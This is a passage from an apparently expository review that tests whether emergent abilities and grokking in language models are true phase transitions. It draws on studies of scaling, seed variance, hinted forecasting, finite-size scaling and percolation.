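For the score to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, (N\*/N)^a has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of 21.9. N must therefore grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a), which is about 10,000 if a = 1/3. For the same rise to take only a tenfold increase in N, a would have to be about 1.34 on that task. This could happen, since the loss on one task may fall faster than the loss on text in general. But most of the steepness would then come from the model's rapid improvement, so compounding alone does not explain every steep rise.

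Smooth improvement does explain smaller jumps in score. With a = 1/3, going from 1 to 20 per cent takes about 23 times the parameters, slightly less than the gap between GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. We would therefore expect smooth improvement to raise a score from near zero to a modest level over such a gap.

### Thresholds under continuous metrics

MMLU is a good place to look for jumps that compounding cannot explain, because its answers are one letter long. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curves when plotted against loss instead of size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start.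 The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75 at best. That is the score for giving all four options equal probability, so the models had at most learned to guess more evenly by then.

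The curve is flat on one side of a threshold and climbs on the other, much like the magnetization near T_c. But the overlap of the three curves suggests that the bend does not sharpen between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, although it should if model size plays the part of system size. The value 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the flat stretch. They scored 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, using a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct option, and grouped the questions by difficulty. Even with this measure, the overall score rose sharply on MMLU and on an arithmetic task, though the curve was smooth for questions in Persian. Below the threshold, scores on easy questions rose with scale and then fell, while scores on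 hard ones fell and then rose, so the two trends roughly cancelled. Some hard questions contained a trap, such as one about the direction in which heat "doesn't" flow. On that question, the smaller models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, below the option that would have been correct without the negation.

### Runs that differ only in seed

Scaling plots usually show a single training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers with 200 different seeds at each size. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

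At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size in most of the range, but the most common score jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered the others. In a similar experiment on counting, a researcher with one run per size could have seen the ability either appear suddenly or improve steadily, depending on the random seed.

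The metric does not explain the split, which persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. There was also a real threshold in model size. No run succeeded in the smallest models, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Larger models were needed before most runs succeeded, so a single run per size would tend to overestimate how large a model has to be.

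Because training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took two models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored either close to zero or at least 25 per cent, depending on the seed. Its loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters, but its training loss did not. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance with every seed.

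Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so the runs in this experiment that scored near zero had failed to learn the answer format, and some of the successful runs had learned little more than the format. The experiment shows that whether a model learns a format can depend on luck. It is unclear whether luck matters as much for the knowledge and reasoning of a fully trained large model.

### Jumps during training

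Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual runs of Pythia models over time, with five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. A typical test was a single prompt that repeated a string of digits but left out the last digit the second time. They tracked the probability of the correct next token, so the metric was continuous and K was 1.

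This probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to complete the repetition, but some of the smaller models never did. Three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list, showed the same pattern.

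Baherwani and colleagues then compared the checkpoints just before and after a jump. Each attention head in a transformer has a pattern of weights that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers copied these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain in probability. In the repetition task, one important head linked each token to the one before it, and another linked each token to the one the model had to copy.

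They also trained small transformers on an artificial task whose correct attention pattern they knew. The loss fell in abrupt steps after long plateaus. When they biased the attention toward the correct pattern, the plateaus disappeared and the models learned almost at once. This supports the idea that the delay comes from the search for a pattern.

The patching experiment is good causal evidence of a change inside the model that the choice of metric cannot explain. It is less certain how sudden the change is. For most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 per cent of the run, and a gradual change within that interval would look like a jump. Probability is also a nonlinear function of the scores the model gives to tokens. With two possible tokens, softmax raises the correct one's probability from 10 to 90 per cent when its score gains 4.4 relative to the other's, so probability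 can rise steeply even if the score rises at a constant rate. This is the same tanh curve as for non-interacting spins, which is steep but smooth. Baherwani and colleagues add that they tested only elementary abilities, in models far smaller than those for which Wei and colleagues reported emergence.

### How sudden steps average to a smooth curve

If each run acquires a skill at a random time, the average over runs at any moment is the share of runs that already have it. With ten runs, the average rises in ten steps of a tenth each, and with hundreds it looks continuous.

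The same can happen within one model that learns many skills. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns discrete skills abruptly but the total loss still falls smoothly. Suppose the network learns the most useful skills first, and the k-th skill contributes an amount proportional to k^(−1−v) to the loss until the network learns it. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−v), by the same sum that Peraza Coppola and colleagues' theory uses for unlearned modes. With v = 1/3, learning the thousandth skill removes only about 0.03 per cent of the remaining loss, which is too little to see in the total.

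A total can change sharply even when none of its parts does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, and that it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

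### Predicting task performance from small models

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that nobody could predict by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. Simple extrapolation is unreliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolated well. Newer methods do better, mostly by finding a signal in models whose scores are still at the floor.

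Patel and colleagues ran a model over expert-written solutions and measured how well it predicted the tokens, weighting some more than others. Using this measure to extrapolate accuracy to 18 times the compute roughly halved the error of existing methods. They also used it to rank 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. The rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on general text. Du and colleagues found a close link between loss and ability among models trained on the same text, but that link evidently does not hold across families.

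*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, so no simple formula fits them all. It replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of many public models. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. But the network relies partly on accuracy from earlier in training, which helps little in predicting an ability when that accuracy is still zero.

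Wu and Lo tried to predict performance on MMLU and two other benchmarks using only results from models below the threshold. They extrapolated performance on the easy and hard questions separately and averaged the two. This predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve did. But they chose the two formulas to match shapes they had already seen, so this is not a very demanding test.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, so that even weak models score above zero. For example, they show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Alternatively, they blend the model's predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit accuracy as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of compute,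 and set the hint level to zero to predict performance without help. In this formula, a given hint is worth a fixed multiple of compute.

Van Adrichem's group got its clearest result from Delphi, a series of models trained the same way with increasing compute. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, which solve no more than 2 per cent of GSM8K's problems unaided. A model with 1,000 times the compute scored 25.9 per cent. The formula predicted this score to within 3 points, while an ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For GSM8K, at least, this suggests that the ability builds up smoothly in models that seem to lack it.

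The Delphi forecasts also depended on averaging over seeds, as Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest. With only the original seed at each level of compute, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and the best Delphi forecasts also needed a suitable stronger model. Of the five families van Adrichem and colleagues tested, only Delphi was designed for studying scaling.

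Researchers tested all these forecasts on existing models whose scores they had set aside. Most attempts to find early warnings inside a network are also retrospective. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually identify the warning sign after training and then look for it in the saved checkpoints. A harder test would be to publish a forecast for a particular ability before anyone trains the model.

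## Has any sudden change in learning passed the tests for a phase transition?

Some abrupt changes in neural networks stay abrupt whatever metric researchers use. They could still be crossovers, and only a comparison between systems of different size can settle that. Such a test needs four things:

- A size variable. Researchers must be able to enlarge the system while keeping everything else about it the same, as they do when they simulate wider and wider magnets.
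- An order parameter, together with a control parameter that is separate from size.
- Sharpening. In larger systems the change must take up a narrower range of the control parameter.
- Growing fluctuations. Repeated runs differ most from one another near the transition, and this peak must keep growing with size. In a crossover it levels off.

A steep curve measured at one size cannot meet the last two requirements. Fitting an S-shaped function to it doesn't help, because non-interacting spins also follow such a curve. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a single transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and reported a transition early in training, when whole words replaced fragments. They used continuous measures to address the objection about metrics, but one model cannot show whether the change would be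 sharper in a larger one.

Some researchers use a looser definition. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, count any sudden shift in behaviour as a phase transition. Their method finds one when they ask a chat model whether a number is larger than 42 and raise the number past 42.

### Grokking, with the modulus as system size

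Grokking, a network's delayed move from memorizing its training examples to generalizing, is the best-studied candidate. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers below a modulus M and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by M. With M = 97, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. The network trains on some of the M² possible pairs and soon gets them all right, but still fails on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs climbs quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

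Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used M as the size variable and the fraction f of pairs in the training set as the control parameter. They argue that raising M enlarges the same task, whereas widening a network makes it a different model. They kept the transformer fixed, so a large enough M would exceed its capacity.

Their order parameter, m, measures how concentrated the network's internal representations are. They recorded the activations just before the output layer for pairs outside the training set, and calculated the variance along each independent direction. m is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five largest directions to the variance in all the rest. It grows when a few directions dominate, as happens when the network generalizes. They averaged m over the last part of training, so it describes the final state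 rather than the moment of grokking.

The first sweep covered 13 prime values of M from 53 to 251 and ten values of f, with 50 seeds for each combination. The rise of m with f became steeper as M increased. To locate the critical fraction, they calculated a Binder-like cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets denote averages over the 50 seeds. Like the ratio Q used for the Ising model, U does not change if m is multiplied by a constant, so curves for different sizes should cross at the critical point. (It is only "Binder-like" because the original cumulant assumes that m is symmetric about zero.) The curves crossed near f = 0.390. A second sweep, with six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions, put the crossing at 0.418 and cut the spread of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with M.

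The crossings are good evidence that the curves share a boundary, with two reservations. First, Bi and colleagues excluded crossings that fell outside the main group. Second, m is a logarithm, so multiplying the variance ratio by a factor adds a constant to m, and U does not cancel that constant.

### Do the fluctuations keep growing?

At each M, Bi and colleagues found the fraction at which m varied most between seeds. They then fitted the height of this peak with two formulas, a power of M and a constant times (1 − e^(−bM)), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a formula's errors with a penalty for each adjustable constant. Lower values are better, and the power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. Both formulas have two constants, so the penalties cancel, and these differences mean that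 the levelling-off formula had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

The power law fits clearly better than one particular alternative, 1 − e^(−bM), which can never grow faster than in proportion to M. But a peak that grew faster than this for a while and levelled off later would also favour the power law in this comparison, and the values of M span only a factor of 7.5.

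*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents on square lattices, shows that an exponent measured over a short range can be misleading. For one model, the fluctuation peak grew roughly as the lattice width to the power 7/4, the exact exponent for the two-dimensional Ising model. The paper calls this match a coincidence. The agents' choices had a bias that acts like a magnetic field, and it weakened rapidly over a narrow range of temperature. This smooth crossover produced a peak that resembled the Ising one.

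The susceptibility that Bi and colleagues measure also grows for a different reason than a magnet's does. A magnet's susceptibility is proportional to the number of spins times the variance of m. As the magnet gets larger, the variance shrinks as L^(−2β/ν), and the susceptibility grows only because the number of spins increases faster. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so the variance itself must be growing in their data. That is hard to reconcile with the standard formula for a continuous transition, m = M^(−β/ν) F, unless β is negative. One possible reason is that their m, unlike a magnetization, has no upper limit.

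It is also unclear whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In 2024, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed a first-order account of grokking in two-layer networks. As Hong and Hong summarize it, memorizing and generalizing are two minima of an effective potential, and the network jumps to the generalizing minimum when that becomes the lower of the two. Near such a transition, some runs should end up memorizing and others generalizing. If a share s of the runs had m = 1 and the rest m = 0, U would equal 1 − 1/(3s), which is negative when s is below a third.

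Bi and colleagues found negative values of U at their two largest moduli. Extrapolating the lowest value of U to infinite M gave −0.67 ± 0.11, whereas the first sweep had given about zero. But the values of m from different seeds formed one group rather than two, so Bi and colleagues left the question open.

They could not determine the exponents either. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, so ν could be anywhere from 0.33 to 2. Data collapse did not narrow this range because the curves overlapped too easily. Without stable exponents, they could not identify a universality class.

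### A renormalization group for neurons

Chen and colleagues tried to calculate the exponents of grokking instead of only fitting them. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all pairs for M = 97, 30 times with different seeds. Their control parameter is training time, measured in epochs (passes through the training data). The variable t is the relative distance from epoch 145, when average test accuracy rises fastest. The order parameter is the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, acts as the field.

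Neurons have no positions, so there are no neighbouring ones to merge into blocks. Chen and colleagues construct the positions as follows.

1. Calculate a coupling for each pair of neurons from the second derivative of the loss. It is strong if the two respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights.
2. Arrange the neurons on a chain so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together.
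3. Merge adjacent neurons in pairs, which leaves 250 blocks, and add up the couplings between their members.
4. Compare the average couplings between nearest and second-nearest neighbours before and after merging. Do this for 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, and fit a linear map from the old couplings to the new.

The map multiplies deviations by 1.571 in one direction and by −1.616 in another. Merging changes the scale by a factor of b = 2, so taking base-2 logarithms of these multipliers, ignoring the minus sign, gives y_h = 0.652 and y_t = 0.692. The exponents follow from the usual formulas with d = 1. In the table, α describes the growth of the heat capacity, with the variance of the loss between runs used in its place. The exponent δ describes the response to a field at the critical point, where m ∝ h^(1/δ).

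| Exponent | Predicted by merging | Fitted directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.556 | 0.549 | 1.2% |
| β | 0.503 | 0.545 | 8.3% |
| γ | 0.438 | 0.480 | 9.7% |
| ν | 1.444 | 1.400 | 3.1% |
| δ | 1.870 | 2.001 | 7.0% |

Two numbers, y_t and y_h, determine all five predictions, so the five successes are not independent. Here the two numbers are almost equal, and setting both to 0.672 would predict all five direct values to within 12 per cent.

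The map is fragile because the fit gives most weight to networks near epoch 145. Five of the 65 combinations carry about 97 per cent of the weight, yet each of the two new couplings requires three fitted constants. The negative factor means that a deviation reverses direction with every merging. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative sign to keeping only two couplings, and they use the factor's absolute value. The formula that links ν and α to the dimension also assumes short-range interactions, but the closest 2.5 per cent of neuron pairs have couplings only 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5 per cent, so the neurons barely form a chain.

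The direct fits also have problems. Those for α, β and γ each cover only about a factor of three in distance from epoch 145, and each uses a different stretch of training. The fit for β starts at epoch 180, but all 30 runs reached 99 per cent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so it mostly describes networks that have already finished grokking. The sum of squared weights is also nonzero on both sides of the transition, so Chen and colleagues subtract its value at epoch 145 and fit the difference. But any smoothly changing quantity moves away from its value at a chosen moment, and over a short range the change can look like a power law.

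The estimate of γ also depends on taking epoch 145 as the critical point. In a magnet, the susceptibility diverges at the critical point, but here the fluctuations in the order parameter peak at epoch 118 and are already falling by epoch 145. The same fall in fluctuations would give γ ≈ 1.4 instead of 0.48 if distance were measured from epoch 118.

The measurement of ν is the most useful direct one because it involves systems of different sizes. Chen and colleagues trained 350 networks with seven values of M and recorded when each reached 50 per cent test accuracy. The relative spread in this time shrank as M^(−0.71), and the test accuracy curves collapsed best with ν = 1.50, close to the predicted 1.444. Grokking therefore also sharpened with M in their experiment. However, linking this result to the prediction requires an extra assumption, because the prediction comes from a chain whose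 length is the number of neurons, which stayed at 500. Averaging over more training pairs could also make larger tasks more predictable without any transition.

The exponents of Chen and colleagues are not comparable with those of Bi and colleagues, because Chen's describe how a network changes over time with a fixed share of the pairs, while Bi's describe how the network's final state depends on that share. The value 1/ν = 0.69 lies between 0.5 and 3.0, but that range includes almost any plausible value.

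Two other studies use the number of network parameters, N, as the system size. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) fed training gradients into a model of earthquakes. Each parameter whose gradient is in the largest tenth passes part of that gradient to its neighbours on an artificial graph, which can set off a cascade. The largest cascade grows as N^D, and in modular addition D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. In a companion study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks learned XOR, which has only four possible inputs. That task has no held-out examples, so it does not show grokking in the usual sense.

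Wang interprets the crossing at D = 1 as a critical point. But each cascade starts, by definition, with a tenth of the parameters, so its size must be roughly proportional to N, and random gradients also give D ≈ 1. The changes in D may well reflect a reorganization of the gradients, but D = 1 is the value one would expect from a system with no correlations.

### Percolation in an artificial language

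The grokking studies look for a transition in data from trained networks. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) first used percolation to predict how the onset of an ability should shift, then tested the prediction. They invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes, and the training sentences showed only some of the valid combinations. A small transformer learned to write sentences, to unscramble them, and to build them from given words.

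The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Accuracy on descriptive properties stayed near 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and began to climb only much later. It then rose to between 30 and 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing the pairs seen in training could yield at most 20 per cent, so the model was generalizing to new pairs.

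The proposed explanation for the late rise treats each entity and each property as a node, with a link between them when a training sentence combines the two. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to properties that the text has mentioned only for "man". Above the percolation threshold, at about √(entities × properties) links, a giant cluster connects enough nodes for the model to infer most of the missing pairs. Training adds links at a steady rate, so the amount of training needed before the onset should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should double it.

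The experiment matched this prediction for two measures of descriptive accuracy. When Lubana and colleagues divided training time by the square root of the number of properties, the points of onset lined up. But for unscrambling descriptive sentences, the training time at onset grew as the number of properties to the power 3/2, so four times as many properties required eight times the training. They don't explain this exponent. They averaged all results over three seeds, which is too few to study fluctuations.

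The theory predicts the shift in onset better than the onset itself. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is only about 4,000 links, but the rise began after roughly 10,000 steps, each with a fresh batch of sentences. A pair presumably needs many repetitions before it counts as a link. Dividing training time by a constant, like lengthening answers in the exact-match calculation, moves a curve along a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. The experiment therefore supports a rule for when the ability appears, but it does not test whether the ability appears more sharply as size increases.

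### Large language models

For large language models, it is not obvious what the control parameter is. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to an enormous set of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both. They also think "emergence" should mean that a model has reorganized internally, and they doubt that a jump in accuracy shows this.

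A system can go through a phase transition even when several variables change at once. Water heated in a sealed vessel can do so, for example, while its temperature and pressure both rise. But the path it follows depends on the vessel, and different families of models also follow different paths, which may be part of why GPT-3 and LaMDA improved at arithmetic at different amounts of compute. A more serious difficulty is that the number of parameters is the natural measure of system size. If it is also the control parameter, there is only one curve, and no curve from a larger system to compare it with.

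*Phase-Transitional Scaling* makes the most direct claim about language models. It describes 12 abilities with S-shaped curves, each with a threshold and a sharpness. The S-shape fitted better in 47 of 48 comparisons, and curves from different architectures collapsed onto a single curve that accounted for 94 per cent of the variance. The thresholds depended mainly on the complexity of the data, and the sharpness on training dynamics. The fits predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws.

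These could be useful forecasts, but they are not evidence of a phase transition. Any set of these S-shaped curves will coincide once each is shifted by its own threshold and rescaled by its own sharpness. Finite-size scaling is much stricter, because a single pair of exponents must align the curves for every size. Fitting better than a power law is also weak evidence, since a power law fits poorly when scores level off at 100 per cent. The reported results include neither a sharpness that increases with model size nor a growing peak in fluctuations.

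*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) states the finite-size formula for language models as a hypothesis, with N in place of L. The models it analyses range from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and come from several families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. They differ in training data and architecture as well as size, so they would not make a clean test of the formula.

Studies that vary the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, examine changes in the text that a trained model generates, not in the abilities it gains with scale. For example, Arnold and colleagues found such changes in a small Pythia model at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5.

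Zhao and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5 comes closer to the right design because the share of exam questions in the training mixture could serve as a control parameter. But it covered only two model sizes, too few to tell whether a peak keeps growing with model size or levels off. Repeating the experiment with five or six sizes from one family could show whether the split between successful and failed runs sharpens around a fixed mixture.
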